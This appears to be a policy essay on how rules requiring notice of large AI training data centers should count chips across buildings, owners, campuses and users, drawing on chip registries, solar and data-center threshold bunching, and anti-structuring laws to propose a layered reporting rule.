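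Fiber orders are the best early evidence that sites are connected, because an order for a private line lists the sites at both ends. But cloud providers connect their sites for many ordinary reasons, so a line shows only that joint training is possible. The absence of a line is becoming weaker evidence against joint training, because newer training methods can work with a small fraction of the bandwidth that older ones need.

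Cloud providers have better records of actual use. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how to recognize a training run that a customer has split among accounts or providers. Providers already know which hardware a customer reserved and for how long, how much data went in and out, and how much energy the job used. They don't record the customer's code or data, and the proposal doesn't require them to.

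Under the proposal, providers would verify customers' identities and report large training jobs to a central body, which could use code numbers in place of names. The body could then see that one customer had jobs at three providers. It would have to add up consecutive jobs as well as simultaneous ones, since a later job can continue training a model that an earlier one started.

Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They count the method as a success if it stretches the work to three years or more, by which time the frontier will have advanced, but they don't claim that it would make evasion impossible. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training.

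The scheme's most doubtful assumption is that the providers will share reports, which they do only in part today. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate. The scheme also can't cover companies that train on their own chips, which include some of the largest developers. The authority would need reports from those companies themselves.

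### Whistleblowers and inspectors

People who work on a training run usually know which sites it uses, something most other evidence can't show. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that AI companies listed for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

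Besides a telephone line for complaints, Baker and colleagues recommend showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot false statements, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. Rewards and anonymity would encourage them to speak. An employee could quickly check a notice that describes two sites as unrelated. But the method depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and fewer people will know as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

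Inspections are of limited help in linking separate sites. An inspector inside a campus can count the chips and see how much network capacity leaves the building, but may learn little about what is at the other end. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to other methods, and say that spreading training over many small clusters makes these inspections harder. Whistleblower programs and records of where chips go could still work when training is spread out this way.

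They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three layers could eventually provide direct evidence of joint training, because the operators of two sites would have to account for what their chips had computed. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade these technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

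Their definition of a large data center covers thousands of high-end chips "even if the chips are distributed over many locations", as long as a single entity controls them. They also address splitting between known and unknown sites. Inspectors would check known sites for undeclared work and search separately for unknown sites, so a developer could stay below the limit in each search and exceed it in total. They suggest setting the limit for each search at half the overall threshold. For a threshold of 101,000 H100s, inspectors would follow up anything above 50,500 in either search.

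### Counting chips instead of sites

A registry of chips avoids much of this work because it counts chips wherever they are. If a company buys 900,000 chips and puts 90,000 on each of ten campuses, the registry lists all 900,000 under its name. Nobody has to prove that fiber joins the campuses or find them all on satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for buildings stops working at a particular facility size, but tracking new chips does not. Their argument relies on the industry being concentrated, since TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them.

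A registry needs a number for every chip. According to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced chips, and manufacturers already tag these chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body to coordinate rules on computing power, recommends starting with a broad definition of which chips to register, because it is much harder to trace and add a chip later than to drop one.

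The registry also needs a record of every transfer, including changes of owner, which matter as much as changes of building if the rule counts capacity by company. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a central database of serial numbers, owners, declared uses and transfers between organizations or countries. Customs officers would check shipments against it. CNAS, a Washington research institute, proposed a narrower version in 2025, in which companies would notify the US government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

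Such records are hard to keep accurate because an AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number of H100s in the 2024 US threshold. According to eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, a 2024 report led by Cambridge researchers warned that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

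Onni Aarne and James Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggest a census of chips already sold, starting from chip makers' sales records. They would set a low minimum size for registration, since the registry would be cheap to run and would make it easier to extend oversight later. They don't expect a complete count, partly because governments could press companies to falsify records.

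A census might trace most AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving around a million untraced. If those were all as fast as an H100, they would be enough for about ten projects at the 101,000 threshold, though they are probably scattered among many owners.

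Some governments may soon learn more about where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill the US Congress is considering for its annual defense legislation, would require a way to check that exported chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. One option is for a trusted server to send each chip a signal and time the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light does in fiber, a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be much more than 100 kilometers away. This is accurate enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not to distinguish two campuses 15 miles apart.

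The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the company's representatives put nothing in writing. Georgetown University researchers compared several methods, Tavenner reports, and found that only timed signals and physical inspections were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable. In more than ten million simulated cases, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did.

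IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining location checks with a central registry. The Chip Security Act wouldn't create the combination that an AI notice rule needs, because the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) applies to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. It would leave out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are.

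Even with perfect records, a chip registry can't replace notice of a planned site, because it lists chips when they are made or bought, which may be long after construction has started. It also records only a chip's owner, so the authority still has to find out who rents the chip and which owners share a parent company. Those questions concern company records and are usually easier to answer than whether ten distant buildings are training one model.

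Scher and colleagues would go further and reduce the number of places to watch. Under their draft treaty, owners would keep their chips but would have to move those in clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of monitored facilities. Sites above 10,000 could be monitored where they are. Consolidating chips this way would make most of the evidence in this section unnecessary, but only a strict treaty could justify the burden.

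### Does multi-site training defeat oversight?

In 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that customers could get around rules requiring cloud companies to check the identity of anyone using more than a certain amount of computing. They could divide a training run, perhaps into three or four parts, so that each facility's share stayed below the threshold. He didn't expect the leading AI companies to do this, and he wasn't sure that training across different companies' data centers would ever work. Developers have since trained models on chips from many contributors, though only far below the frontier.

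Ball's argument is strong against a threshold applied to each facility separately, but much weaker if the authority adds up a customer's use across facilities, as Heim and Egan set out to do in their 2023 proposal and Seferis and Fist in their study.

In 2025 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears were overstated. They said only about a dozen companies owned data centers that could supply enough computing for a frontier model, even across several locations, so a government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers could also share information about their customers, and laying fiber between large sites would require construction that is easy to notice.

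The point about ownership has held up better than the one about fiber. Hundreds of thousands of chips are still expensive however the buyer spreads them out, but sites can now work together over much slower links. The Transformer article itself warned that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, might remove the need for large facilities and big fiber projects. But joint ventures and leasing companies have made it harder to tell which of the dozen companies a given chip belongs to.

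Kryś and colleagues expected the new methods to make training runs harder to detect, and thought that work on customer checks and monitoring was too slow to keep up. But they saw no reason for export controls to lose their value, because a divided run needs at least as many chips as a concentrated one. Rahman, whose 2026 modeling study found that small linked clusters could train large models, similarly argues that splitting makes it harder to escape a registry that covers most of the world's chips, because it wastes some computing and the developer has to acquire more chips.

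The disagreement is partly about how large a project the rule has to catch. Heim and Pilz seem right at 101,000 H100s, because the owners are few, the chips cost billions of dollars, and an authority that adds up sites by company will miss little. At the 16 H100s in the draft treaty, nobody can keep track of individual owners, and satellites don't help.

Thresholds may also have to come down. Ball's other complaint in 2024 was that developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of what matters. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that each time an authority lowers the threshold to keep up, the sites it has to find get smaller, until it can no longer find them from outside. A registry would keep working for longer, but only if it already included the chips sold while the threshold was high.

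## Combining the counts in one workable rule

A rule that uses only one counting unit will miss some large projects and may require notification for others that are large only by that count. Suppose the notification threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 2024 US figure, and one AI developer rents five buildings from three unrelated companies.

### Five buildings, three owners and one tenant

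Campus A has three buildings with 40,000 H100s each. Company X owns two of the buildings and company Y owns the third. Each building takes a year to build, and they open at the end of years 1, 2 and 3, with Y's last. Campus B, 300 kilometers away, has two more buildings with 40,000 H100s each, which company Z opens at the end of year 3. Each company owns the chips in its buildings. The developer rents all 200,000 chips and has fast private fiber between the campuses.

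| Counting unit | Totals to compare with 100,000 | Notice for Campus A? | Notice for Campus B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 40,000 in each of the five | No | No |
| Owner | X 80,000, Y 40,000, Z 80,000 | No | No |
| Campus | A 120,000, B 80,000 | Yes | No |
| User | 200,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Network | 200,000 | Yes | Yes |

An authority that counted by building or by owner would receive no notice of 200,000 chips used by one company, even though nobody in this example has hidden anything. X, Y and Z may never have spoken to one another, and the developer may have rented wherever it could find power.

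The campus count covers Campus A only if the boundary ignores ownership. PJM's proposed one-mile rule added up only affiliated facilities, so it would have split Campus A into totals of 80,000 and 40,000. The network count depends on the speed of the fiber link. At 400 gigabits per second, the link is above the 300-gigabit minimum in the 2024 US proposal, so all five buildings form one cluster. At 200 gigabits per second, they would form two clusters of 120,000 and 80,000, and Campus B would again go unreported.

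If only installed capacity counts, the notice for Campus A is due at the end of year 3, when Y's building opens and the total goes from 80,000 to 120,000 chips. By then the developer has been using X's first building for two years. Counting full build-out helps less than it would with a single owner. X can honestly declare a full build-out of 80,000 chips because it does not know what Y will build next door. Y's later plan for a building of 40,000 then takes the campus over the threshold. Making Y report the whole campus would be odd, since Y owns a third of the chips and may not know how many X has.

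The developer is better placed to report. If it signs each lease just before construction starts, it has 40,000 chips under contract at the start of year 1, 80,000 at the start of year 2 and 200,000 at the start of year 3. Under a user count based on leases, the developer would have to give notice a year before the last three buildings open. But that notice would come after X had finished one building and almost finished the other, unless the developer had planned all five from the beginning and the rule counted plans.

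### The same campus with three tenants

Campus C looks the same as Campus A from the air. One landlord owns its three buildings and the 120,000 chips in them, and rents one building each to a weather service, a drug company and a video platform.

Counting by building or by user gives 40,000, so no notice is required. Counting by campus or by owner gives 120,000. Counting by network also gives 120,000 if the landlord has connected the buildings with fast links, as many landlords would.

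Counting by owner therefore gives the wrong result for both projects, because it misses 200,000 chips that one developer uses together and includes 120,000 that three unrelated users use separately. Counting by user gives the right result for both, but it depends on information that the landlord may not have until late.

Over-counting of this kind does little harm as long as notification only involves filing a form. The form is even useful here, because one tenant could take over all three buildings when the leases end.

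### Sizes just below a limit

Size limits have affected developers' choices in other fields. In England, solar farms of more than 50 megawatts used to need a minister's consent through a national planning process, while local councils decided on smaller ones. The national process is more complex and expensive, according to pv magazine's *UK planning reform targets solar development dead zone* (2024).

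Lord Hunt, an energy minister, told the House of Lords in May 2025 that many solar projects had capped their capacity just below the limit. In the same debate, Lord Teverson said that at every solar farm he had visited in the past few years, the owners gave the capacity as 49.5 megawatts (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The figures support the view that solar developers either stayed below the 50-megawatt limit or went far enough above it to make the national process worthwhile. IPE Real Assets, an investment magazine, counted 1,844 ground-mounted solar projects between 2010 and 2024 that had won planning permission or were waiting for a decision. Only 12 were above 50 megawatts. That alone proves little, because most solar farms might be small anyway. The sizes of those 12 are better evidence, since the smallest was 138 megawatts and the average was 392. The trade body Solar Energy UK also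 reports that nobody proposed a project between 50 and 99 megawatts.

Energy-Storage.news' *UK planning law changes could help mega-projects clear ‘significant hurdle’* reports that respondents to a government consultation gave examples of battery storage projects that developers had capped at 49.9 megawatts, and of others they had split into several projects of that size.

A number just below a limit can also come from the choice of measurement. The Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312* records a question from a member of the public who doubted that a solar farm with 205,656 panels could have a capacity of only 49 megawatts. That is 238 watts per panel, and at 300 watts the total would be 62 megawatts. Both figures could be correct, because panels produce direct current, and the inverters that convert it to alternating current for the grid often have a lower total capacity. The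 law firm Pinsent Masons explains that it was unclear whether panel or inverter capacity counted until the government chose the inverters. An AI rule that didn't specify the number of bits per operation would leave developers a similar but larger choice.

In California, a data center's diesel backup generators count as a power plant. The California Energy Commission must certify any thermal power plant of 50 megawatts or more, but it can exempt plants of up to 100 megawatts, which then need only local permits. According to *SB 1298* (California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy, 2024), an analysis of a bill to raise the exemption limit to 150 megawatts, every application for an exemption since 2011 had been for a data center.

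The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026) counts 19 data centers between 50 and 100 megawatts that have applied to the commission over backup generators. Their average peak demand is 92 megawatts, compared with the 75 expected if sizes were spread evenly over that range. No existing data center in the state uses more than 100 megawatts, and the group thinks the exemption "partly explains" this. But many developers may not have wanted more, since almost 90% of the data center applications and agreements the commission recorded in 2025 were for 100 megawatts or less.

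The bill's sponsors gave more direct evidence when they told the committee that larger data centers would need a higher exemption limit, because companies match their backup power to their computing load. The limit was still 100 megawatts in May 2026.

California officials have also had to decide what to measure. Vantage's McLaren project in Santa Clara has 47 generators rated at 2.75 megawatts each, or 129 megawatts in all, but the California Energy Commission lists it at 98.67 megawatts. Most exempted projects have spare generators in case some fail, and the commission looks at what the whole set could supply. It concluded that the generators at a San Jose project with a combined rating above 99 megawatts could never produce more than 99 together. It also treated McLaren's three buildings as one project, so dividing the site by building would not have helped Vantage.

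These limits matter for an AI notice rule because they can divide AI projects even if no one had AI in mind. At 1,500 watts per chip, 200,000 H100s need 300 megawatts. A company that wanted to put them in California and qualify for the exemption would need at least three data centers, each with fewer than 67,000 chips, well below the AI threshold. Twelve of the 19 data centers are within four square miles in San Jose and Santa Clara. Any that share a user could be parts of a larger project, but their sizes don't show which ones do.

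### What bunching can and cannot prove

Economists call this pile-up of sizes below a limit "bunching." It is good evidence that the limit changed what developers built or declared, especially when the range just above the limit is empty, but it doesn't show that they divided larger projects. A solar farm that really has 49.5 megawatts has broken no rule, even if its owner would have built 70 without the limit. To find splitting, an investigator would have to check whether neighboring projects share an owner, a grid connection or a customer.

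The size of the effect also depends on what developers avoid by staying small. English solar developers avoided a long and expensive planning process, and California's developers avoided full state certification. A company below an AI notification threshold would avoid only filing a form, so bunching below that threshold would probably be much weaker.

England may soon provide a better test. The limit for solar rose to 100 megawatts on December 31, 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026), and the government's impact assessment included plans to check whether projects cluster below the new limit. If projects fill the gap between 50 and 99 megawatts and a new cluster forms at 99, it will be hard to attribute the change to anything but the limit.

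An AI authority could run the same check on its own register, but it would have far fewer cases. Three campuses of 95,000 chips from one developer might be a sign of avoidance, or the developer might have used the same building design three times. The authority also can't learn anything from an absence of bunching, because a company that leaves a site off the register doesn't appear in the figures.

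### Three laws against splitting

US law on cash deposits has the best-known clause against splitting. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a federal crime to break up transactions to evade that report, even if the money is legal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and paid part of it with cashier's checks he had bought at several banks for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury hadn't had to find that he knew splitting the transactions was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a defendant knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

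The criminal ban on splitting deposits to avoid a report backs up a counting rule. Banks must add together the cash transactions they know one person has made in a day, so three deposits of $4,000 lead to a report whatever the reason for dividing them.

Drafters of an AI rule should also avoid a mistake made in enforcing the law against structuring. Investigators relied heavily on patterns of deposits, and some of the small businesses involved had innocent explanations for them. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of seizures and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine cases out of ten. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

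The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses governments instead of owners. Governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to declare them, or to cause a set of chips that would have been a covered cluster to "no longer be classified" as one. The second part would apply if a government meant the chips to fall outside the definition, even if it was not trying to evade anything. It could even be read to cover any reassignment that had that result, whatever the government's aim, though "to cause" more naturally describes an aim.

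The words "no longer" fit a government that splits an existing cluster of 24 chips into 12 in each of two buildings. They fit much less well when a developer has designed five buildings to be separate from the start, because nobody has broken anything up. The draft also forbids owners of small unmonitored sets of chips to network them into a covered cluster, which helps. A notice rule for construction would need to cover a company's plans, with wording such as "divide a project, or plan it in parts".

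China reviews the energy use of large investment projects, including data centers. Under the National Development and Reform Commission's 2023 measures on energy reviews (*固定资产投资项目节能审查办法*), a company that needed a review could not start construction or operate the finished project without one. A 2025 revision keeps the ban on starting construction without a review, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). The 2023 measures also appear to treat splitting a project the same as submitting false documents, and to let the authority revoke an approval obtained by splitting.

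Revocation is a strong penalty because a company that loses its approval can't legally run the plant. A notice rule has no approval to revoke, so the closest equivalent would be for the authority to treat the parts as one project, demand the missing notice and fine the company for the delay.

### Purpose or effect

All three laws raise the question of whether splitting should count only when it is deliberate. A purpose test would not cover the five buildings in the example, because a search of the developer's files would find only ordinary leases.

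A test of effect might cover any arrangement that brings a project below the threshold. That would include a developer who installs 90,000 chips instead of 110,000, which few people would want to punish. To exclude this case, the drafters would have to define the project that the arrangement divided. That means choosing a counting unit, and a good one would make the effect test largely unnecessary.

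Tax law has a version in between. Many tax treaties now contain a principal purpose test, which denies a benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the facts, that obtaining it was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. Officials can rely on evidence such as timing and contracts without proving what anyone was thinking. Suppose X had planned all of Campus A itself, then sold the third building to a new company a month before the notice was due and immediately leased it back. An AI authority could reasonably conclude that X did this to avoid the notice, unless X had another good reason for the sale.

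This works in a country with courts that both sides accept. It would be much weaker between rival governments, because each would probably find the other's explanations unreasonable and neither would accept the other's judges.

English planning law has another tool that requires no finding about purpose. According to a UK government policy paper, a minister can direct some renewable energy projects below the size limit into the national process. An AI authority could have a similar power to demand a full notice from any project it named, but it would already have to know about the project.

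Purpose seems more useful for setting the penalty than for deciding who must report. The developer in the example would have to file because its total is 200,000, and if it had misread the rule in good faith, it would file late and pay little or no fine. A company that had split the same project to stay off the register would have to file the same form and pay a large fine. The authority would then have to prove intent only in the few cases where it wanted to punish someone.

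### Who bears the cost of a wide count

A US government estimate suggests that reporting takes little work when the threshold is high. In the Federal Register, BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected at most 15 companies to report, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". If 15 reported, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or two months of one person's work. Much of that time would have gone to answering questions about AI models and safety tests, which a notice about buildings would leave out.

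The estimate is two years old, and BIS expected the number to grow. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database now average about 157 megawatts of computing equipment, so a typical large site is around the size of the threshold. But a handful of companies own or rent most of these sites, and the burden depends more on the number of companies than on the number of sites.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, objected to the proposal. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar argued that computing thresholds could burden open-source projects and miss some of the most capable models. The concern about open-source projects matters for reports on models, but hardly any such project will have 100,000 chips. Omaar is right that thresholds could miss capable models, and this would be a good reason not to use a register of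 buildings to judge which models are dangerous.

Wide counts are more burdensome than narrow ones, mainly because the company that has to file may not know the total. At Campus A, X and Y would have to tell each other how many chips they have, even though they compete for tenants. The rule can avoid this problem if each owner reports only its own buildings and the authority adds up the counts. The trigger must then be low enough that each owner reports before the campus as a whole reaches 100,000.

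The California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy notes that data center projects often change hands at any stage, including between the state exemption and the local permits, or halfway through construction. The duty to update a notice should therefore pass to the buyer along with the land. Otherwise a project could reach full size under an owner who had never filed anything.

Companies will worry about disclosing secrets. The US proposal would have treated every report as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. BIS still considered the information sensitive enough to ask the public how to store it. A site's location and power supply are often in public permits, but the tenant's name and the opening date may be secret. The developer could send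 those directly to the authority, so that its landlords and their other customers never see them.

This kind of confidentiality doesn't help under a treaty, because the notice goes to the government the company most wants to keep it from. Governments could exchange locations, capacities and dates without tenants' names, but then they couldn't check each other's user counts.

Ordinary cloud providers would face the most repetitive reporting, because a large one is always above a company-wide threshold. BIS's proposal let companies simply confirm that nothing had changed since the last quarter. A standing list of sites above a minimum size, which the provider updates each quarter, would be much less burdensome than a separate notice for each change.

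A single form for grid planners, air regulators and an AI authority would be less work than three, as long as the AI authority could keep its part confidential. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants California to require data centers to report their location, peak demand, electricity use and use of backup generators. The state's energy commission now gets much of its information on energy use in commercial buildings from a voluntary survey, and often has to guess.

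### A rule in layers

A layered rule would require a short form once a campus reaches a low capacity threshold, and a longer form once the company-wide total reaches a higher one. The figures below are only examples.

| Layer | Trigger | Who files | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 25,000 H100-equivalents planned on one campus, whoever owns them | Each owner, for its own buildings | Location, power, phases, dates, main tenant if known |
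| Company | 100,000 in total that a company and its affiliates own, operate or have reserved | The company | All its sites above 5,000, and which ones it uses together |
| Presumption | Large sites with the same main user | The user, if it disagrees | Why the sites are separate projects |

In the five-building example, X files a campus form before it starts its first building, because it plans 80,000 chips. Y and Z file theirs before construction in year 3. None of them needs to know anyone else's numbers, because the authority can add up the chips on Campus A. The developer's leases pass 100,000 chips at the start of year 3, so it files a company form listing all five buildings. The authority then presumes that the 200,000 chips are one project, and the developer can accept this or explain why they are not.

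The landlord of Campus C files a campus form and, because it owns 120,000 chips, a company form. Both list three tenants with 40,000 chips each. No presumption arises because the buildings have different users, and the tenants file nothing unless they have a lot of capacity elsewhere. The landlord does slightly more paperwork than it would under a perfect rule.

The presumption puts the burden of explanation on the company, the reverse of FERC's rule for small power plants. The company might show that Campus A runs models that answer customers' questions all day while Campus B trains models for a different division. But the company can change this arrangement in an afternoon, so an accepted explanation should hold only while it remains true, and the company should have to report when it no longer is.

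Two limits with different counting units also make bunching less useful. A developer that kept every campus at 24,000 chips would need nine campuses to reach 200,000 chips, and would still have to file because of its company-wide total. To avoid filing either form, it would also have to divide the chips among at least three companies that didn't count as affiliates. Ordinary business reasons could hardly explain that, so a clause against deliberate splitting would have a reasonable chance of working. Indiana's electricity tariff already combines a limit for each site with a limit for the customer's total, and large technology companies agreed to it.

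The low campus trigger would bring in more owners. At 1,500 watts per chip, 25,000 H100s need about 37 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 megawatts. That range is a rough upper limit on the number of forms, and the true number would be well below it because many of those data centers are smaller than 37 megawatts or have few AI chips. Sites that reach the trigger are also large enough to be visible in satellite images, so an authority would have some chance of noticing a missing form. It couldn't check the company total this way and would depend on cloud providers' records, chip sales and honest answers.

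A foreign developer could rent in several countries and stay below 100,000 in each. Landlords would still name it as the main tenant on the campus forms, if they knew, but the authorities would have to share their forms to see the total. The presumption would also work poorly between governments. A national agency can hear a company's explanation and a court can review the decision, but a government would want to inspect a rival's sites before believing its explanation. A treaty might do better to keep the campus layer and replace the other two with a limit on each country's undeclared total, like the one for small amounts of nuclear material.

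Any figures in such a rule will become outdated. England set its 50-megawatt limit in 2008, when that was a large solar farm. By 2025, as Lord Hunt explained to the Lords, better panels had pushed medium-sized farms over it. Ministers took 17 years to change the number, and left projects already in the planning system under the old one. AI chips improve much faster than solar panels. A new chip five times as fast as an H100 would bring a campus to the 25,000 trigger with only 5,000 chips, so drafters would need to set review dates in advance. Raising the company total too readily could let developers train ever larger models without notice, but never raising it would mean that companies with no part in frontier AI had to file.
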